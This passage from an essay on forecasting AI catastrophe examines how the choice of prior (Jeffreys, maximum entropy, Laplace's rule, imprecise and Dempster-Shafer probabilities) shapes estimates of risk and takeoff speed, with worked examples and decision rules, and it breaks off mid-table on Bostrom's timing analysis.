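Chappell's arithmetic is right, and it is even simpler for the probability of catastrophe. The total probability is at least the weight on any one model multiplied by the risk in that model. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise ended at 0.12%, so that person could give a combined weight of at most 0.12% to models in which catastrophe is certain. But we can't derive the weights from this arithmetic, and choosing 1% is no more neutral than choosing 1 in 100,000.

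One commenter, David Mathers, gave reasons for putting more weight on the time of perils than on Carol. The time of perils is much less specific, so it could come true in many more ways, and people generally want to survive and will probably keep working to reduce the risk. This would make Thorstad's last claim, that risk stays low once it has fallen, more likely, but it is weaker support for risk falling by four or five orders of magnitude.

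## Jeffreys priors and other rules for choosing a prior

Thorstad and Chappell couldn't agree on which low probability to start from, and neither could prove the other wrong. Statisticians have long looked for formal rules that would settle such disputes by assigning a single prior to each state of ignorance. If such a rule worked for AI, two people who knew equally little would have to state the same probability of catastrophe. Most of these rules are meant to repair the principle of indifference so that the answer no longer depends on how someone describes the problem.

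### Bertrand's chord

The standard test is Bertrand's problem of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Its three answers come from treating different things as equally probable.

| What we treat as equally probable | When the chord is longer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction from one fixed end of the chord | The direction falls in the middle third of the range | 1/3 |
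| Every distance between the chord and the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every point in the circle, as the chord's midpoint | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that 1/2 was correct. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that we should be indifferent between problems instead of events. Bertrand didn't say how large the circle is or where it lies, so if his question has an answer, the answer can't depend on either.

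Let R be the circle's radius and r a distance from its centre. If the circle's size makes no difference, the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within r of the centre must be (r/R)^q for some positive number q. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is then (1/2)^q, which could be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the circle's position makes no difference either. A long straw that falls across two slightly displaced circles makes a chord in each, and the chords follow the same distribution in both circles only if q = 1, so the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the results of 128 successful tosses closely matched this prediction.

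Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the straws were part of the argument from the start. Suppose we pick the chord's midpoint by throwing a dart and then lay the straw across it. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it is, so the same requirement now gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. If we pick a point on the edge by spinning a needle, and spin again for the chord's direction, the same symmetries give 1/3. Shackel similarly objects that Jaynes answered a question about long lines crossing many circles, which Bertrand never mentioned.

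Another response is that Bertrand asked several questions at once, each with its own answer. Shackel rejects this too, because the principle of indifference was supposed to apply even when we don't know how the chord is selected. His objection seems especially strong for AI, where nobody can name a process that selects a takeoff speed.

Jaynes admitted that he couldn't solve every problem of this kind. If a mixture of water and wine is known to be at least half wine, the chance that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 with a uniform prior on the share of wine, and 1/3 with a uniform prior on the ratio of water to wine. Jaynes suspected that such a problem leaves so much open that no prior can respect all its symmetries. Norton gives a simple example of conflicting symmetries, a diamond-shaped board with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares. If each row is equally likely to contain a hidden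 coin, the single squares at the top and bottom have a probability of 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5, but it would have 1/5 if each column were equally likely.

Someone who can't choose between scales might average the answers from each, but the result then depends on which scales are included. For the chord, the mean of the three answers is 13/36, or 36%. For the takeoff example, the mean of 9%, 50% and 91% is 50%, but adding a fourth prior, uniform on the square of the duration, lowers it to 38%.

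Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, proposed averaging over every possible way of tossing a given object. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends the idea against Shackel with two theorems. Any averaging that treats equal-sized parts of the range alike gives the uniform prior. But no prior stays the same under every stretching of the range, so averaging can't determine which parts are equal in size. Sassoli de Bianchi uses the object being tossed to determine this: a stick gives 1/2, two pebbles on the edge of the circle give 1/3, and one pebble inside it gives 1/4. There is no such object for takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then allowed.

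### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed a rule based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The maximum entropy rule is to choose the prior with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly, so two outcomes at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, while two at 90% and 10% have 0.33. If we know that "no catastrophe" has a probability of 80%, for instance, and the other outcomes are extinction and permanent loss of control, the rule gives those two 10% each.

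If we know nothing, the maximum entropy rule gives every outcome on a finite list the same probability, so catastrophe still gets 50% on a list of two and 20% on a list of five. For a continuous quantity, the usual formula for entropy depends on the parameter we choose. Maximising entropy over takeoff durations between 0.1 and 10 years gives a uniform prior on duration and a 9% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Maximising it over the corresponding speeds raises that chance to 91%.

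Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, argue that the rule can't solve the chord problem either. Infinitely many priors over the chords have unlimited entropy, so they tie for the maximum. If these priors disagree about the chance of a chord longer than the triangle's side, Bertrand's problem remains. If they agree, the chance has to be 1/2, because every prior that favours longer chords has a mirror image that favours shorter ones. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 to chords less than half as long as the side, and 1/2 to chords between half the side and the whole side. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, as they did for Keynes's coloured book. They add that excluding priors with unlimited entropy wouldn't help, since two of Bertrand's original answers would then tie for the maximum.

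### The Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, wanted a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. His solution was to derive the prior from the data that someone could collect. This requires a sampling model, which gives the probability p(y|x) of each possible observation y for each value of the unknown quantity x. The Fisher information measures how well the observations distinguish x from values close to it:

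I(x) = average of (d ln p(y|x) / dx)²

The average covers the observations we would expect if x were the true value. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of this quantity:

p(x) ∝ √I(x)

To see why a change of scale leaves it intact, let z be another way of measuring x. By the chain rule, the slope of ln p with respect to z is the slope with respect to x, multiplied by dx/dz. Squaring and averaging gives I(z) = I(x) · (dx/dz)², so

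√I(z) = √I(x) · |dx/dz|

This is the change-of-variables formula that a uniform prior did not satisfy in the cube factory. We get the same prior whether we calculate the Jeffreys prior for x and convert it to z, or calculate it for z directly. *Deterministic Objective Bayesian Analysis for Spatial Models* (2023) gives the general version of this argument for several parameters.

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, work through the case of an event with the same unknown chance θ in each of n trials. The Fisher information is n/(θ(1 − θ)), so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It is highest near 0 and 1, where a small difference in θ is easiest to detect. It puts 6.4% of its weight on values of θ below 1%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior on θ. Sosa and colleagues check that starting from the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), leads to the same prior.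 If the prior is instead uniform on the log-odds, the resulting probabilities can't add up to 1, even after one observation.

A scale parameter is a quantity that stretches all the observations in proportion, such as the average length of a series of waiting times. The Jeffreys prior for a scale parameter is proportional to 1/x, which is the log-uniform prior. If takeoff duration is also a scale parameter, its Jeffreys prior is the log-uniform prior, which gave 50% whether the parameter was duration or speed.

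### A prior from imaginary data

Jeffreys' rule needs a sampling model, and AI catastrophe doesn't have one. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) emphasises that a Jeffreys prior comes from the measuring apparatus and procedure, "not from thinking about the parameter". No one has measured a takeoff, so we would have to invent the procedure. We could imagine many civilisations whose takeoffs vary around some average length, as waiting times do, and put the log-uniform prior on that average. But our own takeoff could be much shorter or longer than the average. With a range of 0.1 to 10 years, putting the prior on the average of this invented population, instead of directly on the length of our takeoff, raises the chance that ours takes less than a year from 50% to 60%.

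Even with real data, an estimate based on the Jeffreys prior depends on the sampling model. Suppose a tester runs 12 safety tests on an AI system and it fails three. If the tester planned 12 tests from the start, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the Jeffreys prior gives an expected failure rate of 26.9%. If the tester planned to stop at the third failure, the number of tests follows a negative binomial distribution. The Jeffreys prior is then proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), where θ is the failure rate, and the expected failure rate is 24%. Sosa and colleagues point out that getting different estimates from the same test results violates the likelihood principle, under which conclusions should depend on the observed data and not on results that the tester might have obtained.

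Many Jeffreys priors are also improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite. The prior 1/x is one of them, so the takeoff example needed bounds, and moving those bounds shifted its answer between 33% and 67%. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, warn that very wide bounds can be more dangerous than none. When the data are too weak to settle a question, a prior without bounds usually fails in an obvious way, while a bounded prior gives an answer that looks reasonable but depends on where the bounds were set.

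The width of a prior matters most when we compare theories. Suppose 100 measurements of a safety technique's effect average 0.3, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. We want to know whether the technique has any effect. If it has one, our prior for its size is a normal distribution centred on zero. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the data favour an effect by about 9 to 1. If its standard deviation is 1,000, which may look like a weaker assumption, the same data favour no effect by about 111 to 1. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that using vague priors will make the choice between rival models of AI depend only on the evidence.

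According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys himself turned to other methods when his rule gave results that differed too much from common practice.

### Several outcomes and several steps

The Jeffreys prior stays consistent under smooth changes of scale, but not under every change of description. *A default prior for regression coefficients* (2018) takes a quantity whose Jeffreys prior is uniform and describes it by its sign and size instead. The Jeffreys prior on the size is then not uniform. Someone who first asks whether AI will make the world better or worse, and then by how much, could therefore get a different prior from someone who puts both on one scale.

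The Jeffreys rule also doesn't determine how to divide up the possibilities. The Jeffreys prior for a single yes-or-no event is symmetrical, with a mean of 50%, so if catastrophe is treated as one such event, that is its probability. If catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with its own Jeffreys prior, its probability is 6.25%. If it is one of five possible outcomes, its probability is 20%. Plain indifference gives the same answers.

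A long list of categories can even outweigh the data. Berger and colleagues describe three observations spread over 1,000 categories, with two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, or 500 imaginary observations compared with three real ones. The two categories that contain all the data therefore get a combined probability of only 0.8%. A uniform prior is worse because it adds a whole observation to each category. Berger and colleagues recommend adding 1/1,000 instead, which gives the two categories probabilities of about 50% and 25%. Before any observations, however, all three priors give each category a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the initial probability still depends on how many categories are listed.

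José Bernardo and James Berger developed reference priors to improve on Jeffreys priors when there are several unknowns. A reference prior is the one under which we expect to learn the most from the data. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025) gives the measure of this learning as the average distance between the probabilities before and after seeing the data. Berger, Bernardo and Sun made the idea rigorous in *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009), so that conclusions depend only on the assumed model and the data.

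With several unknowns, we also have to say which one we most want to learn about. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, note that the latest version of the method requires a strict ranking of all of them. The ranking makes no difference in some models, including the Dhillon distribution, but it does for a list of outcomes. Before any observations, the reference prior gives an average probability of 50% to whichever outcome interests us most, however long the list. If one person is most interested in extinction, another in permanent loss of control, and a third in a golden age, each would start at 50% for their own outcome. Each prior is consistent by itself, but the three people have the same information and can't all be right.

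Berger and colleagues consider this dependence necessary and give a good example. Suppose we measure many unrelated quantities once each, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A uniform prior works well for each quantity on its own. But if we use it to estimate the average of their squares, the estimate is too high by 2, and measuring more quantities doesn't reduce the error. A probability of catastrophe also combines many uncertain inputs, so a prior that looks harmless for each input can distort the combined probability.

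### No catastrophe so far

There is one record to which these rules seem to apply directly: AI has not caused a catastrophe in any year so far. Suppose the chance of one is the same unknown θ every year. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave θ a uniform prior in the eighteenth century. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is

∫₀¹ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ / ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 2)

The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/(n + 1) instead. Peter Walley's model, which uses imprecise probabilities, gives a range for the same record.

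The number of years depends on when we start counting. At the end of 2026, four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and seventy since the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

| Prior and start of the record | Catastrophe in the next year | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, from 2022 | 16.7% | 94% |
| Jeffreys, from 2022 | 10% | 77% |
| Laplace, from 1956 | 1.4% | 51% |
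| Jeffreys, from 1956 | 0.7% | 30% |

Starting the record in 1956 instead of 2022 lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe in the next year by a factor of 12 to 14, whereas switching from Laplace's rule to the Jeffreys prior roughly halves it. The early years are evidence of safety only if AI could have caused a catastrophe then, and the computers of 1956 could not have. But starting in 2022 discards nearly all the data, so the answer mostly reflects the prior. If the danger rises as AI improves, the assumption of a constant yearly chance is wrong for both records.

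One must also choose how long a trial lasts. Before there is any record, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of an event in the first trial. The chance of an event in the first year is therefore 50% with yearly trials, 92% with monthly trials and 99.7% with daily trials. The difference shrinks as the record grows. After four years without an event, yearly trials give 16.7% for the next year and monthly trials give 19.7%.

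Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule that avoids choosing a trial length. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

t / (T + t)

After four years without an event, the time-invariant rule gives a 20% chance of one in the next year. After seventy years, it gives 1.4%. Laplace's rule approaches the same results as the trials get shorter, and a uniform prior on the yearly rate of events gives them exactly. The scale on which the prior is uniform still matters, because a Jeffreys prior, which is uniform on the square root of the rate, gives 10.6% after four years. The time-invariant rule removes the arbitrary choice of trial length but still needs a starting date.

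The plan for collecting data causes more trouble with human extinction than it did with the safety tests. Nobody would keep counting after extinction, so stopping at the first event is arguably the right model. The Jeffreys prior for that plan puts infinite weight on yearly chances near zero, and no number of years without an event corrects this, so we have to set a minimum yearly chance ourselves. After four years without an event, the chance of extinction in the next year is about 4.5% if that minimum is 1 in 1,000, and 1.9% if it is 1 in a million.

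Maximum entropy can give even worse results. A commenter on *The zen of maxent as a generalization of Bayes updates* describes applying it to whole sequences of outcomes, which makes every sequence equally probable. The chance of an event in the next trial then stays at 50% regardless of earlier outcomes. Such a prior would give a 50% chance of catastrophe next year even after a million safe years.

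### Semi-informative priors

The researcher Tom Davidson adapted Laplace's rule to estimate the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people. His *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with other plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, his *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. These are probabilities that AGI arrives, and estimating the probability of catastrophe would take further steps.

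As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the model treats the development of AGI as a sequence of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a judgement about how hard such projects usually are. If the first trial has a probability f, then in the simplest version the chance of success after n failures is

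1 / (1/f + n)

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. With f = 1/300, the chance for the next year is 0.33% after four failed years and 0.27% after seventy, so the starting date hardly matters. The choice of f matters a great deal. After seventy failed years, f = 1/100 gives 0.59% and f = 1/1,000 gives 0.09%. The estimate now depends mostly on a judgement about the world rather than on the formal rule, and people can at least discuss that judgement. Davidson also varied how quickly failures lower the estimate, and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

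He also considered defining trials by researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. This can change the result a lot when effort is growing. Suppose we apply the time-invariant rule to total effort. If annual effort has long grown by 10% a year, next year will add about a tenth to everything done so far, and the chance of success next year is 9%. If it has doubled every year, next year will add as much as the whole past, and the chance is 50%. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a commenter proposed counting the people interested in the question. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one probably lives close to the arrival of AGI.

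A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", and that the chance of success in one trial is no guide to the chance in later ones. This is a fair criticism of the number f, which describes a trial that nobody can identify. A more practical limitation is that the model accounts for how long people have been trying but not how far they have got. Davidson intended the model as a starting point for people who had not yet looked at the details of AI, and the rapid progress since 2021 is a good reason to move away from it.

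## Imprecise probabilities

The formal rules don't determine a unique prior for a quantity such as takeoff speed, but a person who can't choose between priors can keep several. In the takeoff example, priors uniform on duration, on its logarithm and on speed gave a 9%, 50% and 91% chance, respectively, of a takeoff shorter than a year. Someone who keeps all three has an imprecise probability of 9% to 91%.

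### Sets of priors

Such a belief is a set of probability functions, each of which gives every event a precise probability. The lower probability of an event is the lowest value any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. When evidence arrives, the person updates each function separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members hold precise opinions and together represent one person's beliefs.

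The two bounds leave out some of what the committee agrees on. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The members' probabilities for drawing blue range from 0 to 2/3, as do those for yellow, but every member gives "blue or yellow" exactly 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. With a set of functions, both choices make sense for someone who prefers known odds.

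The philosopher James Joyce defends sets of priors because a single number can't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose you have seen a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and no tosses of another. Someone using single probabilities would probably say 50% for both. Someone using sets would give a range close to 50% for the first coin and could give a range from 0% to 100% for the second. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference in evidence affects how each credence changes, since one more toss hardly moves the first 50% but moves the second a lot. That seems right, though it doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the first coin before seeing another toss.

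Sets of priors also avoid the conflict between duration and speed. Jake Chandler argues that anyone who suspends judgement about a quantity X should also suspend judgement about 1/X, which describes the same thing. If suspending judgement means treating equal intervals alike, no single prior can do this for both quantities, but the set of all priors can. Climate scientists face the same problem with the time that ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls.

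Bounds are also useful when nobody knows how the steps to a catastrophe are related. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Two steps at 90% each have a joint probability of 80% to 90%. In the combined example of capability, takeoff and alignment, the logarithmic scales give 12.5% if the three are independent. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0% to 50%.

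### Walley's model

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which he presented in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), was designed so that the answer would not depend on how someone divides the possibilities into categories. Suppose an outcome has occurred n times in N trials. A Dirichlet prior, the standard kind for a list of outcomes, works like s imaginary trials in which a share t had that outcome. The probability of the outcome in the next trial is then

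(n + st) / (N + s)

Laplace's rule for a single yes-or-no event has s = 2 and t = 1/2. Walley fixed s but let t take every value between 0 and 1, so the probability runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

Neither bound depends on the number of categories. In Walley's example, which Bernard (2006) uses in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, six draws from a bag of marbles give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next marble is red is 25% if the categories are red and not red, 22% if they are red, blue and green, and 12.5% if there are ten possible colours. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 12.5% to 37.5% in all three cases, the same bounds that Lee calculates in a worked example for a statistics package. Bernard's *Analysis of Contingency Tables Using the IDM* states that none of the precise priors proposed for ignorance gives the same answer however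 the colours are categorised while respecting the likelihood principle, which the Jeffreys prior violated in the example of the safety tests.

With no events in N trials, the interval is 0 to s/(N + s). If s = 1, four years without an AI catastrophe give 0% to 20% for the next year, and seventy years give 0% to 1.4%. These upper bounds match those from the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. With s = 1 they also don't depend on the length of a trial, so monthly trials still give 0% to 20% for the next twelve months. They do depend on the starting date and on the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. For a catastrophe by 2100, the four-year record gives 0% to 95%.

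The choice of s determines how fast the interval shrinks. It starts at 0% to 100%, and its width halves after s trials. With s = 1, one safe year lowers the upper bound to 50%. After four safe years, the upper bound is 20% with s = 1, 33% with s = 2 and 71% with s = 10. Someone who expects the danger to come only from much more capable AI would consider four safe years weak evidence, and a low s excludes that opinion from the set in advance. Walley's model removes the dependence on categories but still requires a judgement about how much each trial should count, because if s could take any value, the upper bound would stay at 100% however long the record.

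### Belief and plausibility

Lohn recommends a different way of recording ignorance, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, the accusation supports guilt to a degree of 80%, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness could still have named the right person. In this theory, Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

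An expert's opinion about AI catastrophe then consists of three numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I] = [certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, ignorance]

Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For rolling a star on Lohn's half-seen die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, matching the earlier answers.

Lohn uses the triplets to show that the skeptics and the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise could have held the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their initial median probabilities were 0.1% and 25%. He converts a triplet to a probability with the formula C/(C + N).

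| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these numbers, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they did differ in Belief.

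The resulting probability also depends heavily on the conversion formula. The formula leaves ignorance out, so the concerned group's 25% rests on the 0.2% of the total that isn't ignorance. Lowering N from 0.0015 to 0.001 would raise the probability to 33%. If ignorance were instead split equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the concerned group's triplet would give 50% and the other triplet 25%. For the die, leaving ignorance out gives 1/3 and splitting it equally gives 5/12. Anyone who needs a single number at the end therefore has to decide how to treat ignorance, much as they would have had to choose a prior at the beginning.

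Combining experts' estimates requires another choice. Lohn imagines two independent experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of no catastrophe, the other 20% and 80%. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% agreement on no catastrophe. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to 100%, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also considers experts who assign everything other than their certainty of catastrophe to ignorance, and an analyst who treats the first two experts as only 30% reliable.

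| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |

Bayes' theorem also gives 4.2% if the two experts have independent evidence and both started from a prior of 50%. So the list of outcomes can matter here too. If the experts had split their probability of no catastrophe equally between two good outcomes, agreement on each would be 17%, and Dempster's rule would give catastrophe 8.1%.

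Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that none of them is always best. In Lotfi Zadeh's example, one doctor gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, and another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour. Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but many people who write about AI risk have read the same arguments. Lohn adds that triplets are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

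### Sets that never learn

Evidence can narrow a set of priors. Suppose we learn something about AI research that is ten times as probable if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. The evidence multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by ten under every prior in the set, so an interval of 9% to 91% becomes 50% to 99%.

If the set contains every probability from 0% to 100%, the same evidence leaves it unchanged. Each probability between the two extremes rises, but a lower one rises to take its place. Excluding exactly 0% and 100% doesn't help, because the set still contains probabilities arbitrarily close to them. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It is awkward for anyone who adopts the widest set because they know nothing, since they then can't learn from any evidence short of proof.

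Walley accepted this result. He thought the widest set was a trivial model of a trivial state, and recommended sets that are nearly as wide but still allow learning, like the one in his own model. Susanna Rinard argues that the widest set is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would drop from the set any probability functions that gave the evidence a very low probability. Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise models do better than precise ones at combining coherence, learning and insensitivity to irrelevant changes of description.

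The objection is more serious for people who use sets so that their beliefs reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out their dilemma. If they include every prior that the evidence allows, they may never learn, but if they leave some out, they seem to need a reason that doesn't come from the evidence. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is widespread. For AI catastrophe, the dilemma seems real but not fatal. A person can reasonably exclude a prior under which takeoff almost certainly takes between four and five years, because nobody has reason to be that sure. But they should admit that excluding it is a judgement.

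### White's coin and Elga's bets

Evidence can also widen an interval, which philosophers call dilation. In a version of Roger White's coin example about takeoff, a friend knows whether takeoff will be fast (less than a year) or slow. The friend paints over both sides of a fair coin so you can't tell which is heads, then writes the true answer, "fast" or "slow", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands with "fast" on top.

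Before the toss, the probability of heads was 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if takeoff will be fast, so the probability of heads is 9% to 91%. It would have been the same if "slow" had come up. White finds this absurd, because you knew in advance that either result would leave you with that interval, so you had no reason to wait for the toss before adopting it.

Joyce replies that the result carries information for every member of the committee except one who gives a fast takeoff exactly 50%. A member who gives it 9% and sees "fast" thinks that word is probably the false one, so the coin probably landed tails. That member's probability of heads falls to 9% after "fast" and rises to 91% after "slow", so the two results produce different sets of functions even though the interval is the same. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar effects arise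 in many theories that don't use imprecise credences.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a practical problem. A bet that pays $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50 before the toss, but anything from −$7.73 to $12.73 afterwards. A person who judges bets by their worst expected value would accept it before seeing the coin and refuse it afterwards, so they would pay up to $2.50 not to look. For someone with a precise credence, free information never has a negative expected value.

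Adam Elga's argument uses two bets. The first pays $15 if takeoff is fast and loses $10 if it is slow, and the second pays $15 if takeoff is slow and loses $10 if it is fast. Each has an expected value between −$7.73 and $12.73, so it seems permissible to refuse the first, and then to refuse the second. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga argued in 2010 that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, and concluded that rational people have precise credences. Chandler, along with Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found a kind of rule that does forbid it, and Elga conceded the point. Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule may permit refusing both bets without being irrational, and that the rule that forbids it implies odd choices in other cases.

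People who know that both bets are coming can consider them together and take the $5. A series of decisions nobody can foresee is harder to handle, and is closer to what governments face with AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that trouble with decisions doesn't show that the beliefs are wrong. Similarly, someone who can't compare two careers may choose badly over time, but that doesn't prove all careers are comparable.

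### Who chooses the set

The interval of 9% to 91% looks like an honest summary of ignorance about takeoff, but it depends on having considered exactly three scales. A prior that is uniform on the kth power of the duration, still between 0.1 and 10 years, gives a fast takeoff the probability

1 / (1 + 10^k)

Duration is k = 1, speed is k = −1, and the logarithm corresponds to the limit as k approaches 0. Including squares (k = 2 and k = −2) widens the interval to 1% to 99%, and including cubes widens it to 0.1% to 99.9%. Allowing every power extends it to everything between 0% and 100%, and belief inertia returns. To get a useful interval, someone has to decide which scales are reasonable, the same kind of decision a single prior required.

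A set of priors can still make the decision less arbitrary. Few people would defend a prior uniform on the cube of the duration, but many would find it hard to choose between a prior uniform on duration and one uniform on speed. Some philosophers reply that we could be uncertain about which precise credence is right without having an imprecise credence. But turning that uncertainty into a single probability would again mean averaging over an arbitrary list of scales.

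Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that a person with an imprecise credence can rationally pick a precise one arbitrarily, but that it is always irrational to move from a precise credence to an imprecise one without new evidence. If so, a forecaster with an imprecise credence who is pressed for a number can rationally give one. Readers would need to know that the number was picked arbitrarily, because other forecasters with the same beliefs could pick very different ones.

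### Choosing without a single probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country. The government can do nothing, adopt an emergency plan that costs 5 units and halves the damage, or make full preparations that cost 35 and prevent all the damage. The table gives each action's expected loss, including its cost, under each of the three takeoff priors. The last column gives the action's largest regret, which is the most its expected loss could exceed that of the best action under the same prior.

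| Action | Fast takeoff 9% | 50% | 91% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 50 | 90.9 | 55.9 |
| Emergency plan | 9.5 | 30 | 50.5 | 15.5 |
| Full preparations | 35 | 35 | 35 | 25.9 |

A worst-case rule picks the action whose highest expected loss is lowest, which in this example is full preparation. A government that follows the rule acts as if it were 91% sure of a fast takeoff. Only the most pessimistic prior in the set affects the decision, so adding an even more pessimistic one can change it. Minimising the largest regret instead favours the emergency plan, whose expected loss is never far above that of the best action.

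The maximality rule is more permissive. It rejects an action only if another action is better under every prior in the set. Here it rejects nothing, because each of the three actions is best under one of the priors. It would also allow a fourth action that costs 18 and prevents 70% of the damage, with expected losses of 20.7, 33 and 45.3. That action is not best under any of the priors, but no alternative beats it under all three. A stricter rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi would exclude it, because that rule requires an action to be best under at least one prior in the set.

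Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the combinations in which it fails badly, and then try to improve it. In the takeoff example, they would find that doing nothing is best only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below 10%, and that full preparations are best only if it is above 60%. Decision-makers could then argue about whether the chance is above or below those thresholds, which is easier than agreeing on a number. Someone still has to choose which assumptions to vary and over what ranges, and the runs won't show any failure that the model can't represent.

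### Bostrom's range of risks

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does something similar with the probability of catastrophe itself. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if it might kill everyone at once but would otherwise cure ageing. He assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if people survive its arrival. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when the risk x satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so when x is below about 97%.

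He then allows for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of other causes. These are some of the optimal waiting times he calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
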